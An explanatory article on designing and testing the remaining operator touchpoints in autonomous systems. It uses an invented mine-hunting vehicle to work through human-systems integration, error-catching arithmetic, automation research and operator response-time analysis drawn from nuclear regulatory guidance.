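# Designing and testing the remaining operator touchpoints in autonomous systems

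## What operator touchpoints are and how autonomy removes them

An autonomous system is a machine or piece of software that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control. Examples include drones, driverless cars, underwater vehicles, and software agents that edit files or place orders. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers of autonomous military systems, also centers its definition on delegation. It distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), which is one means of making the delegation work. A vehicle that runs on hand-written rules, without machine learning, can still be autonomous.

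Delegating a task to an autonomous system seldom removes people altogether. Someone still sets up the mission, authorises it, answers the system's queries, takes over the controls or stops the machine. Each of these is an operator touchpoint, a moment when a person can give the system an input that changes what it does. A map showing a vehicle's position is a touchpoint only if the person watching it also has a control that acts on the vehicle.

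Human-systems integration (HSI) is the discipline responsible for making those moments usable. It means designing, building and sustaining a system so that people can do their tasks with it effectively and safely. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) divides it into seven domains: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, habitability, safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability. Even a stop command involves several of them. Human factors engineers decide where the control sits and what the operator sees beside it, trainers decide whether the operator has ever practised using it, and manpower planners decide how many other vehicles the operator is watching at the time. Department policy calls for HSI planning to begin early in a programme and for managers to weigh the domains against one another.

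Testing shows whether the result works. Developmental testing is done during development to find and fix faults. In operational testing, representative users try the system in realistic conditions. Under US rules, developmental testers start while the requirements are still being written, so that they can measure every key requirement. The Department of Defense concedes that this early involvement has often been minimal on traditional systems, and argues that autonomous systems need it far more because engineers have to build the means of testing into the design. Adding a missing control to a finished vehicle also costs much more than adding it to a drawing. The companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), names HSI among the areas where testing helps to avoid costly rework.

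Practice lags behind the guidance. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have focused on the technology's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits with its operators, which may also affect performance. The department's own manual on autonomy lists its immature models and measures for human-machine teams among the unsolved problems.

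### In, on and out of the loop

The human's position is usually described in relation to a loop. A person is in the loop when the system recommends an action and the person must approve or reject it. A person is on the loop when they monitor the system and step in only if something goes wrong. A person is out of the loop when the system runs without human oversight or intervention. The Department of Defense points out that a single system may operate in any or all of these modes at different times, depending on its design and the scenario, so one mission can involve all three.

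The department's example of mixed autonomy is a ground vehicle driving to a destination. On clear roads it navigates without oversight, so people are out of the loop. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room, and a remote operator has to act before it can continue. The operator guides it through a one-lane stretch with a flagger, and it returns to full autonomy beyond the construction zone. If a supervisor with a working stop command had been watching it on the clear roads, that supervisor would have been on the loop. Testers need to examine such a vehicle with and without people involved, and during every changeover between the two. They also need to test what happens when the design relies on a human response and none comes.

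People outside the test community use the phrase much more loosely. In February 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who gave much the same reading five years later, saying that under the policy a human operator "has always been in the loop".

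The policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that both definitions rest mainly on what the human operator does. Choosing the target is therefore a required touchpoint for a semi-autonomous weapon, while activation may be the last input that anyone has to give an autonomous one. The official's statement fits an autonomous weapon only if "in the loop" means only that somebody switched the weapon on.

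These wordings may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate the existing categories, including "operator-supervised" and "semi-autonomous". A list of the inputs a person can still make, and when they can make them, is harder to misread than these labels.

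### Fewer touchpoints, fewer corrections

In an April 2024 framework for testing HSI in AI-enabled systems, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) stated that more autonomy leaves the operator fewer touchpoints, and therefore fewer chances to troubleshoot or to correct a wrong input. The CDAO (2024) announced the framework the following month, together with frameworks for testing models, systems integration and operational use.

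This is true almost by definition rather than by experiment, because an operator who no longer makes a decision during the mission has no occasion to revise it. It is easier to overlook that many corrections were never anyone's formal duty. A person who steers a vehicle by hand keeps noticing things, such as a picture that looks odd, a shoreline on the wrong side or a motor that sounds strained. Requirements don't list this noticing, so a designer who automates the steering can remove it without realising. However, an operator with fewer inputs also has fewer chances to enter a bad one, and designers can create touchpoints that a conventional vehicle never had, such as the ground vehicle's call to its control room.

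The CDAO framework also uses the term "user touchpoint", meaning an event that brings users into the development of a system. An operator touchpoint is part of the running system, and the number of one kind can rise while the other falls. For example, a programme might consult its users every month and still field a vehicle that accepts a single command. A contract that requires "more touchpoints" without saying which kind could lead a developer to schedule more meetings. From here on, "touchpoint" means an operator touchpoint.

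The CDAO gives the example of an underwater minesweeper. The operator of a conventional vehicle might follow its sonar and track on a screen and control it over a cable, while the operator of an autonomous one might enter a search area, launch the vehicle and wait for it to come back.

| What is wrong | Operator who controls the vehicle throughout | Operator who only starts the task |
|---|---|---|
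| One corner of the search area has the wrong coordinates | Sees the track leave the channel and redraws the area | Can catch the error only before launch |
| The sonar settings do not suit the seabed | Sees a cluttered picture and changes the settings | Must know the seabed and the right settings in advance |
| A current pushes the vehicle off its line | Steers back and repeats the missed strip | Relies on the vehicle to detect the gap and fill it |
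| The software classifies a mine as a rock | Takes a second look from another angle | Finds out afterwards from the recorded data, if at all |
| A friendly vessel enters the area | Holds the vehicle or recalls it | Relies on the vehicle's own avoidance and on what the planners arranged |
| The battery drains faster than expected | Cuts the search short | Relies on the rule for low power that the vehicle carries |

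The wrong corner deserves the most attention because nothing malfunctions. The vehicle searches the wrong rectangle thoroughly, returns on time and reports the task complete, and ships then enter a channel that nobody has cleared. Self-diagnosis is little help, since every internal measure shows a successful mission. The mistake can only be found by a person who knows which channel the commander meant, or by a separate check of the mission against that channel. For the autonomous vehicle, this has to happen before launch.

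So the operator who only starts the task has to know at the start most of what the other operator could learn along the way. Ordinary preparation covers the currents, traffic and seabed at the site for the whole mission, not only at launch. The operator also needs boundary awareness, which means knowing the conditions in which the vehicle works, those in which it fails and those in which nobody has tested it. The operator needs a mental model of how the vehicle decides that is good enough to predict what it will do with an object it cannot classify. Finally, the operator has to know the fallback, which is what the vehicle does by itself when no person responds, because surfacing in a shipping lane and settling on the seabed are very different outcomes.

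Operators cannot acquire this knowledge unless someone has produced it. The Department of Defense wants testers to establish when a system performs effectively, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and where its performance remains uncertain. The minesweeper's operator needs nearly the same information before pressing the button. The department also observes that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. For the minesweeper, this shift is only partial, because testers can map the vehicle's limits but the operator must still judge, on the day of the mission, whether a particular stretch of water lies within them.

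### How touchpoints disappear

The minesweeper's operator loses most touchpoints because the designers gave the task to the machine. This deliberate kind of removal is the easiest to inspect, because a competent programme records it in its function allocation, the document that assigns each task, with its authority and responsibility, to a person or to the machine. A reviewer can read the document, object to a line and ask for the task to be returned to a person. Touchpoints also disappear in other ways, and when they do, the function allocation may not change and a diagram of the system may still show a human with a control.

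One of these is speed. A control is useful only while an intervention can still prevent harm, and people need time to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. If a machine completes an action two seconds after the first sign of trouble and its supervisor needs eight seconds to respond, the supervisor will press the stop button six seconds too late, even if the button works. The supervisor is then on the loop in name only. A software update can also create this problem by making the system faster without changing the operator's console, so a test of the button alone would miss it.

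A lost communication link removes touchpoints less predictably. The control exists and there may be ample time to use it, but the operator's input never reaches the vehicle, or the operator never receives the information that would have prompted it. Sea water blocks most radio, so an underwater vehicle without a cable spends much of its mission beyond easy reach. On land and in the air, the cause may be an enemy. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the 2012 edition of the weapons directive quotes jamming, spoofing and decoys from the department's list of what can make such systems fail. An opponent who jams a link is likely to do so when the operator wants to send an input. If the ground vehicle beside the construction crew cannot get its signal through, the remote operator has no touchpoint, and the outcome depends on whether staying parked is safe.

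Finally, touchpoints can disappear when the operator has too little attention to use them. If one person oversees twelve vehicles, each vehicle sends a request every ten minutes, and each answer takes a minute, the operator has twelve minutes of work in every ten. Every vehicle still has all its controls, and they would all pass a test with one vehicle and one operator. But some requests will wait too long, and a vehicle that fails without sending a request may get no attention at all. Plans for large fleets add to this pressure unless the number of operators grows with them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, with a mission to rapidly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities."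 Manpower is part of HSI, so the number of these systems each operator will oversee is an HSI question from the start.

These causes can occur together, and then fixing only one may achieve nothing. For example, a flotilla of autonomous minesweepers might have a task that designers have automated, a poor acoustic link, and a single operator for all the vehicles. Even with a better link, the operator could correct a vehicle only if they were watching it at the right time and the designers had kept a command for making the correction.

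## Why each remaining touchpoint carries more risk

The operator of a cabled minesweeper can notice at any time during the mission that one corner of the search area is wrong, but the operator of an autonomous one has to notice before launch. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how much this difference can matter, although the answer depends heavily on a few assumptions about people.

### The arithmetic of lost checks

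Suppose that a set-up error occurs with probability e and that the operator then has n touchpoints at which to notice and correct it. If the operator catches the error at each touchpoint with probability p, independently of the others, the error gets past all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of missions that go ahead with an uncorrected error is therefore e(1 − p)^n.

For illustration, let e be 5% and p be 50%. Of 10,000 missions, 500 start with an error. Six checks, each catching half the remaining errors, leave about 8, or 0.08% of missions. One check leaves 250, or 2.5%, which is 32 times as many. To match the six, a single check would have to catch 98.4% of errors, which would be hard for someone reading coordinates off a screen before launch. The programme could make set-up more accurate instead, but the error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.16%.

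By the same calculation, removing one of six checks lets through about 8 more errors in 10,000 missions, while removing the only check lets through 250 more. The operator may be just as attentive in both cases, but with a lone check, nobody else will catch what the operator misses. If distraction cuts the chance of catching an error at one check from 50% to 25%, about 4 more errors get through when there are six checks, and 125 more when there is only one.

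The loss also depends on how many errors operators caught at the removed checks. If operators catch 20% of errors at each check, six checks leave 1.3% of missions with an error and one leaves 4%, a ratio of about 3. If they catch 80%, the ratio is 3,125. A programme therefore gives up little by removing touchpoints at which operators rarely noticed anything.

### Errors that no second look will find

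The weakest assumption is that the checks are independent. An operator may well spot a mistyped digit on a second look, but one who has misunderstood which channel the commander wants cleared can check the wrong rectangle six times and approve it each time.

Suppose a fifth of set-up errors rest on a misconception of this kind, which no check exposes. Then 1% of missions start with a misconception and 4% with an ordinary slip. One check now leaves errors in 3% of missions and six checks leave them in 1.06%, so the ratio between the two falls from 32 to 2.8. Misconceptions make up 94% of the errors that survive six checks, and a hundred more checks of the same sort would still leave errors in 1% of missions.

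A programme that can add only one more check should therefore choose a reviewer who received the commander's order separately over a second look by the same operator. The second look reduces the 3% to 2%, while the reviewer reduces it to 1.5% if they catch half of all remaining errors, including the misconceptions.

Checks can also fail together without anyone holding a misconception, because some errors are harder to see. If operators catch half of the errors 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, and the first check leaves 2.5% as before. But six checks leave 1.3%, because the early checks remove most of the obvious errors, leaving mostly obscure ones for the later checks. An analyst who measured the first check and assumed that the other five worked equally well would greatly overrate the old system, and so would overstate how much protection automation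 had removed.

Dependence can also work in the opposite direction, because the checks that automation removes may be better than the one it leaves. Before launch, the operator has only the plan to inspect. During a cabled mission, the operator can see on the screen when the track leaves the channel, and this new evidence may correct even a misconception.

### What automation does to the person who remains

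In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the results of their actions within seconds, soon enough to correct their own errors. She contrasted this with aviation researchers Wiener and Curry's examples of people who, without adequate feedback, made the same types of error in setting up automatic equipment and in monitoring it. If one mistaken belief affects both tasks, monitoring is not an independent check on the set-up.

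Her wider argument implies that automation can lower p as well as n. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought to support. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Monitoring for rare events strains attention, and skills fade without use, but Bainbridge also described a problem that would affect even an alert, well-practised operator.

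An operator who has to intervene suddenly in an automated process must act on minimal information about its current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By the time they took charge, they had worked out predictions and decisions that would be useful later. An operator called in suddenly has had no such preparation. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which holds the readings steady until the controller can compensate no longer. The operator then sees no trend until the process is almost out of control.

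Designers often have a computer make decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The operator then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if someone must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that this person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

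In the earlier example, suppose that these difficulties halve the catch rate at the one remaining check, to 25%. Errors then survive in 3.75% of missions, 48 times the rate with the original six checks. Bainbridge's short review draws on other people's studies and on experience in industry, and she does not estimate how much worse an operator becomes.

### Experiments on the degree of automation

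Later researchers tried to measure part of the effect by ranking systems by degree of automation. The degree rises when automation does more of a given stage of the work, or when it extends to later stages, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the meta-analysis supported the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, in which more automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails.

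Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation from −1 to +1, where +1 means that results improved with each step up in automation.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must suddenly do the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
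| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. All three averages were significantly different from zero, though the last only barely. But of the eleven individual experiments, five found that situation awareness fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team attributes this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose the actions. Where recovery is a serious concern, they advise keeping people involved in at least some of the choosing and carrying out of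 actions. An autonomous minesweeper leaves people no part in either, since it chooses and carries out every manoeuvre itself. However, the researchers picked out the six experiments after the main analysis, and not all of them measured recovery, so the −0.90 figure is tentative and needs follow-up.

These correlations cannot be used to estimate p because they show the direction of an effect but not its size in errors or seconds. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. They also had to take over manually when the automation broke down, whereas nothing breaks down in the wrong-corner case. The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's view of what happens to people outside the loop, but it supports the arithmetic of set-up errors only indirectly.

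### The dispute over complex work

Because few of these experiments used professionals, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged their findings in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

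Wickens and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal. Their most important objection was that the automation kept working in the failure scenarios. It guided crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve in that system that did not close. More help from a working assistant could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, but this would tell us little about what happens when the assistant gives a wrong step or stops working.

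They also questioned the measurements, because the crews had rated how important various plant readings were, and a competent operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference. And when asked directly about being out of the loop, the operators gave answers that did follow the predicted trend. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their own meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they called the question open.

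The criticisms of the simulator study are strong enough that it shouldn't be treated as a refutation of the lumberjack effect. But the study doesn't support the effect either, because the operators' ratings are opinions about a risk and their measured performance did not get worse. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued more generally, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks can't reliably predict performance in a control room. If they are right, a programme would have to study its own operators with its own system, even if more laboratory results became available.

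*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) uses simulated air traffic control to examine how the reliability of a lower degree of automation affects people's detection of a failure at a higher degree. This matters for any estimate of p because operators usually bring habits from their previous system. Two equally skilled operators might catch different shares of errors at the same touchpoint because their previous equipment failed at different rates.

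The basic arithmetic still holds, but the disagreement weakens the claim that automation always makes people worse at the inputs they still provide. Good automated support may well make them better, particularly when the support keeps working and the fault is elsewhere.

### Interventions that spoil a good plan

Operators can introduce errors at a touchpoint as well as correct them. They sometimes change correct coordinates to wrong ones, recall a vehicle that was doing well, or take over when they should have waited. If each of six interventions has a 1% chance of spoiling a correct plan, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. That is more than the 5% of missions that started with a set-up error. Removing interventions can therefore lower the total risk, which is the best argument for removing them.

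Research on people gives it some support. In the meta-analysis, the clearest effect was in routine work, where more automation was associated with better performance. Bainbridge described a study in which computer aid made results worse because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. She also pointed out that a person who takes over after monitoring for a long time may make the process oscillate, then struggle to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy control.

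The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. The table below uses the same figures as before, with independent checks, and adds the 1% chance that each intervention spoils a correct plan.

| Interventions after set-up | Missions with a wrong plan if interventions never do harm | If they can spoil a plan for good | If later interventions can repair a spoiled plan |
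|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Six | 0.08% | 5.8% | 2.0% |

If the plans that interventions spoil stay spoiled, two interventions are best, leaving 3.2% of missions with a wrong plan, and six are worse than none. If operators have a 50% chance of noticing and undoing a spoiled plan, as they do with any other error, six interventions are again better than one, though far less than 32 times better. A design that lets operators reverse a change can therefore justify more touchpoints than one in which every command is final.

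Whether an intervention helps also depends on how many plans are wrong beforehand. With these figures, it repairs more plans than it spoils only when more than about 2% are wrong. Below that level, almost every plan the operator touches is already correct. If a programme greatly improves its set-up process, a touchpoint that used to prevent errors may therefore start to add them.

This calculation treats all wrong plans as equally harmful, but they seldom are. Recalling a minesweeper unnecessarily might waste a day, while declaring an uncleared channel safe might lead to the loss of a ship. If an uncorrected set-up error does 50 times as much harm as a spoiled plan, the break-even point drops from about 2% of plans to about 0.04%, and an intervention with many false alarms can still be worth having. The break-even point rises when intervening is more dangerous than not intervening, for example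 when a hasty takeover could cause a collision and the vehicle could have stopped safely by itself.

### When the claim holds

A remaining touchpoint can matter more even though the system as a whole has become safer. Suppose that each operator check catches half of the errors that reach it, and that automated planning cuts set-up errors from 5% of missions to 0.1%. With only one check, 0.05% of missions still have an error, which is fewer than the old system left after six checks. But no later check can now catch what that one misses. A developer's report that total risk has fallen and a tester's report that more depends on the operator's last input can therefore both be true.

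Each remaining touchpoint carries more risk if operators used the removed touchpoints to catch errors that the remaining check can miss, and nothing has replaced those touchpoints. This claim is strongest where the later touchpoints supplied new evidence, as the minesweeper's track did, and where operators could reverse their own mistakes.

This argument fails when the old touchpoints were a formality, or when they all depended on the same mistaken belief. It also fails when designers have replaced the lost human check with an equally good automatic one. For the minesweeper, this could be software that compares the search area with a separately stored outline of the channel and refuses to launch if they differ. The outline must be stored separately because checking against coordinates that the same operator typed would repeat the operator's mistake. Removing a touchpoint also adds no risk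 if nobody could have used it in time. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

A programme can find out which of these conditions apply while it still has the old system. Before the minesweeper's cable is removed, observers can log every intervention on ordinary missions, noting what prompted it, whether it corrected an error that earlier checks had missed, and whether it made matters worse. The Department of Defense lists removing or greatly reducing operators' involvement among the new challenges of testing autonomous systems, and calls for iterative evaluation as the systems' capabilities grow. The log would give the first evaluation a baseline that would be much harder to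 reconstruct after operators stop intervening.

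## Listing the touchpoints and the time available at each

An intervention log shows where people correct an existing system. Designers of a system that hasn't been built yet have no log, so they have to work out the touchpoints from the design. They write down who does what and mark every point where a person can change the outcome. For each point, they record what the person sees, what that person may do, how long they have, how long they need, and what happens if nobody acts. Then they rank the points by how much harm a missing or wrong input could do.

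### Who does what

Listing the touchpoints starts with the function allocation. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe how nuclear designers allocate functions. The designers identify the functions the plant must perform, then decide whether people, automation, passive features, the inherent characteristics of the design or some combination should perform each one. Task analysis then identifies what operators must perceive, decide and do to carry out their share.

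For an underwater vehicle, an entry such as "navigation: vehicle" is too coarse. The vehicle may steer itself, but people still choose the area, decide whether it may leave that area to avoid a trawler, and decide what it should do if it loses track of its position. Each of these decisions needs its own line, naming the role that has the authority to make it and the role that answers for the result. Lines for faults and bad conditions need the most care, because a tired designer is likely to write only "operator" there.

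That habit produces leftover allocation, in which the operator gets whatever the engineers could not automate, as Bainbridge warned. Each task may look reasonable alone, such as classifying unclear sonar contacts or helping the vehicle when it is lost. But a strong current can blur the sonar images and push the vehicle off its route at the same time, so the operator may have to do both tasks at once. The operator may also be no better than the software at classifying a blurred image.

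Designers can identify tasks left to people only because the software cannot do them by writing beside each human task why a person will do it well, and with what information. A person may not be able to do the task either. If nobody can, the programme can gather better evidence, such as by sending the vehicle past the object again from another angle, or change the mission so that the task never arises, such as by treating every unclear contact as a mine.

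Some function allocations also make people responsible for outcomes they have no practical way to change. An officer may have to certify a channel as safe after seeing only a message that the search is complete. A supervisor may be held responsible for a collision that developed too fast for anyone to prevent. This is unfair, and it is dangerous because the person is counted as a safeguard and so nobody designs a real one.

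To find these mismatches, reviewers can check each line to see whether the person responsible for the result would have the information, the authority, a working control and enough time. If any of these is missing, the programme has to supply it or move the responsibility to someone who has the means, such as the mission planner or the designer. Moving the responsibility gives the problem to someone who can fix it, but does not by itself make the mission safer.

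### Finding the points and filling in the table

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a systematic way to find touchpoints. The analyst draws an activity diagram with one lane for the person and another for the machine, and marks every arrow that crosses between them. An arrow from the person to the machine is a touchpoint. An arrow from the machine to the person carries information, and if no such arrow comes before a touchpoint, the person may have to use the control without the information they need.

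They then check each crossing against a list of ways it can fail. Their example is an imaginary AI tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The recommendation may change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. After enough of these failures, controllers may start to ignore the tool or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The paper has only this one example and doesn't compare the method with others, so it can't show that analysts who draw the diagram find more problems. Still, testing only the tool's accuracy wouldn't reveal that a correct recommendation takes too long to understand.

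The table below applies the procedure to an invented mission. An uncrewed vehicle hunts for mines with sonar in a shipping channel for ten hours while a support ship waits nearby. Every two hours the vehicle surfaces at a planned point, exchanges data by radio for ten minutes and dives again. The ship can also reach it underwater by acoustic link, but only near these points. One operator on the ship handles the vehicle, and an officer commands the mission. The times are also invented, and a real programme would have to measure them.

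| Rank | Touchpoint and authority | Information shown | Time available | Time required | If nobody acts | Worst result of a missing or wrong input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer accepts the search result or orders another search | Coverage map, list of contacts, sonar recordings | 6 hours | 3 hours | Channel stays closed | Ships enter a mined channel |
| 2 | Officer approves, changes or rejects the search area before launch | Planned area drawn over the ordered channel | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | Vehicle stays on deck | Part of the channel goes unsearched |
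| 3 | Operator labels a contact that the vehicle cannot classify | Two sonar images and a position | 10 minutes | 4 minutes per contact | Vehicle records a possible mine | A mine goes into the record as a rock |
| 4 | Operator halts the vehicle's ascent when a boat is near | Alarm, radar track, surfacing point | 10 seconds | 8 seconds (median) | Vehicle keeps rising | Collision with a small boat |
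| 5 | Operator recalls the vehicle | Battery level, position, fault messages | 10 minutes in every 2 hours | 2 minutes | Vehicle carries on until its battery runs low | Loss of the vehicle |
| 6 | Operator changes the sonar settings at the first surfacing | Sample images | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Vehicle keeps its settings | Another day of searching |

The table needs separate columns for the effect of inaction and the worst result because they can differ completely. If nobody approves the search area, the vehicle stays on deck and no harm follows, but if the officer approves the wrong area, ships may sail into unsearched water. Accepting the final result ranks first because it is the last chance to catch mistakes in the search area and the labels. The search area ranks above the labels because a wrong area can hide many mines, not just the one hidden by a wrong label.

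The same operator has to change the sonar settings and label the contacts during the same ten minutes on the surface. With two unclear contacts, the two tasks take 14 minutes, although each row seems to allow enough time on its own. The designers could keep the vehicle on the surface for longer, or let it record the remaining contacts as possible mines, which would take up some of the mine-disposal team's time but would not endanger a ship.

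The recall fails for a different reason, which is that the vehicle may not surface in time. Suppose a leak will disable the vehicle in 30 minutes. If the leak is equally likely to start at any time between surfacings, the vehicle will surface within those 30 minutes in only about one case in four. In the other three, the operator has no touchpoint, however quickly they can press the button. The vehicle therefore needs its own rule for responding to leaks.

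### Calculating the chance of being too late

The operator who has to halt the ascent has 10 seconds, and the median response time is 8 seconds, so half of all responses leave less than two seconds to spare. The chance that an intervention fails is P(time required > time available). Calculating it requires knowing how much response times vary, as well as the median.

Response times often cluster at the quick end, with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution has this shape: the logarithms of the times follow the ordinary bell curve. Suppose that the median is 8 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. If the operator has t seconds, the chance of being too late is

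1 − Φ(ln(t/8) / 0.5),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 10 seconds, ln(10/8) is 0.223, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.446. About 33% of the curve lies above that point, so the operator is too late in a third of cases. With 20 seconds the figure falls to 3%, and with 30 seconds to 0.4%.

In the invented mission, the operator starts with 20 seconds and loses half of them to delays. The vehicle signals its ascent over the acoustic link at a depth of 20 metres and rises at one metre a second. Software on the ship then compares the surfacing point with the radar tracks of nearby boats and sounds an alarm if a boat is too close.

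| Delay | Seconds left for the operator | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3% |
| Announcement takes 2 seconds to reach the ship | 18 | 5% |
| Software takes 4 seconds to check the tracks and sound the alarm | 14 | 13% |
| Command takes 2 seconds to reach the vehicle | 12 | 21% |
| Vehicle takes 2 seconds to stop rising | 10 | 33% |

The delays make failure ten times as likely, and a test of only the operator and console would miss them. Eliminating the four-second alarm delay would lower the failure rate to 13%. Training would have to cut the median response from 8 seconds to 5.7 to achieve the same improvement. But the software may be using those four seconds to rule out boats that will pass at a safe distance. Removing the delay could therefore cause more false alarms, and an operator who hears many of them may respond more slowly or halt safe ascents.

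The easiest remedy is to halve the ascent speed, so that the vehicle takes 40 seconds to reach the surface. After the same delays, the operator has 30 seconds, and the chance of being too late drops to 0.4%. Announcing the ascent at 40 metres would have the same effect. Neither change requires a better operator or a new display, but a designer is unlikely to think of them unless the table includes the times.

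These results depend as much on the spread of response times as on their median. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time is 0.8 instead of 0.5, an operator with 20 seconds responds too late in 13% of cases instead of 3%. The time available also varies. If it has a median of 20 seconds and the same spread as the original response times (0.5), and the two vary independently, the operator is too late in about 10% of cases. That rate would be higher if the most confusing situations also left the least time, as they may well do in a crowded harbour. The same calculation applies to a driver taking over from an automated car, or a crew with seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, but each case needs its own measurements.

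### How the nuclear regulator judges a manual action

For decades, nuclear regulators have had to judge similar claims about people. After a fire, some plants rely on operators to leave the control room and open valves or pull circuit breakers by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, issued in 2007 as NUREG-1852, is a guide for the staff who decide whether relying on these actions is acceptable.

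An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can complete it dependably in varying conditions. One success in three attempts would show that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. Halting the vehicle's ascent when the operator has 10 seconds to act works two times in three, so it is feasible but far from reliable.

The NRC measures the time available from the cue for the action to the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts. An analyst who starts from the physical time to harm must therefore subtract any delay before the cue. The timing method in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* has separate terms for the whole time window, the delay until the cue, the median response time and the time needed to carry out the action.

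The NRC's analysis has four parts. Plant staff estimate the time available, allowing for how fast the fire might damage equipment. They estimate the time required to diagnose the problem and act, and check it with a timed demonstration. They then compare the two times. Finally, they allow for anything absent from the demonstration that could slow people down in a real fire, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a less practised crew. The guide warns against picking the most recently trained crew for the demonstration. Its timelines also account for one operator doing several jobs in sequence, the check that revealed the overcrowded ten minutes on the surface.

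In 2004 the NRC convened six experts to decide how much more time operators should have than an action takes in a demonstration. In one scenario, a fire threatened a plant's cooling system. Two operators went to separate rooms, pulled breakers, closed a valve and reported by radio, which was assumed to take 24 minutes in a demonstration. The experts estimated that it would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves that the operators needed open, and the experts added 11 to 28 minutes to a demonstrated time of 32. They concluded that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC later abandoned the rule for which it had convened the panel, but it kept the exercise as an illustration and says that analysts need not always show a factor of two.

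Designers of fast-moving systems should be wary of using this factor, because the experts were thinking of trained crews and jobs that take about half an hour. For the operator who halts the ascent, twice the median is 16 seconds, which still leaves an 8% chance of being too late. Doubling the median keeps failures below 1% only if the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time is no more than about 0.3. The time from a single demonstration may also differ from the median. More than a quarter of this operator's responses take under 6 seconds. If the demonstration took 6 seconds, doubling it would give 12, and 21% of later attempts would fail. For short actions, the programme needs many timed attempts by many operators.

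The NRC accepts that a yes-or-no analysis may be impossible for complex actions that must be done in a relatively short time, which it treats as "tens of minutes, at most".

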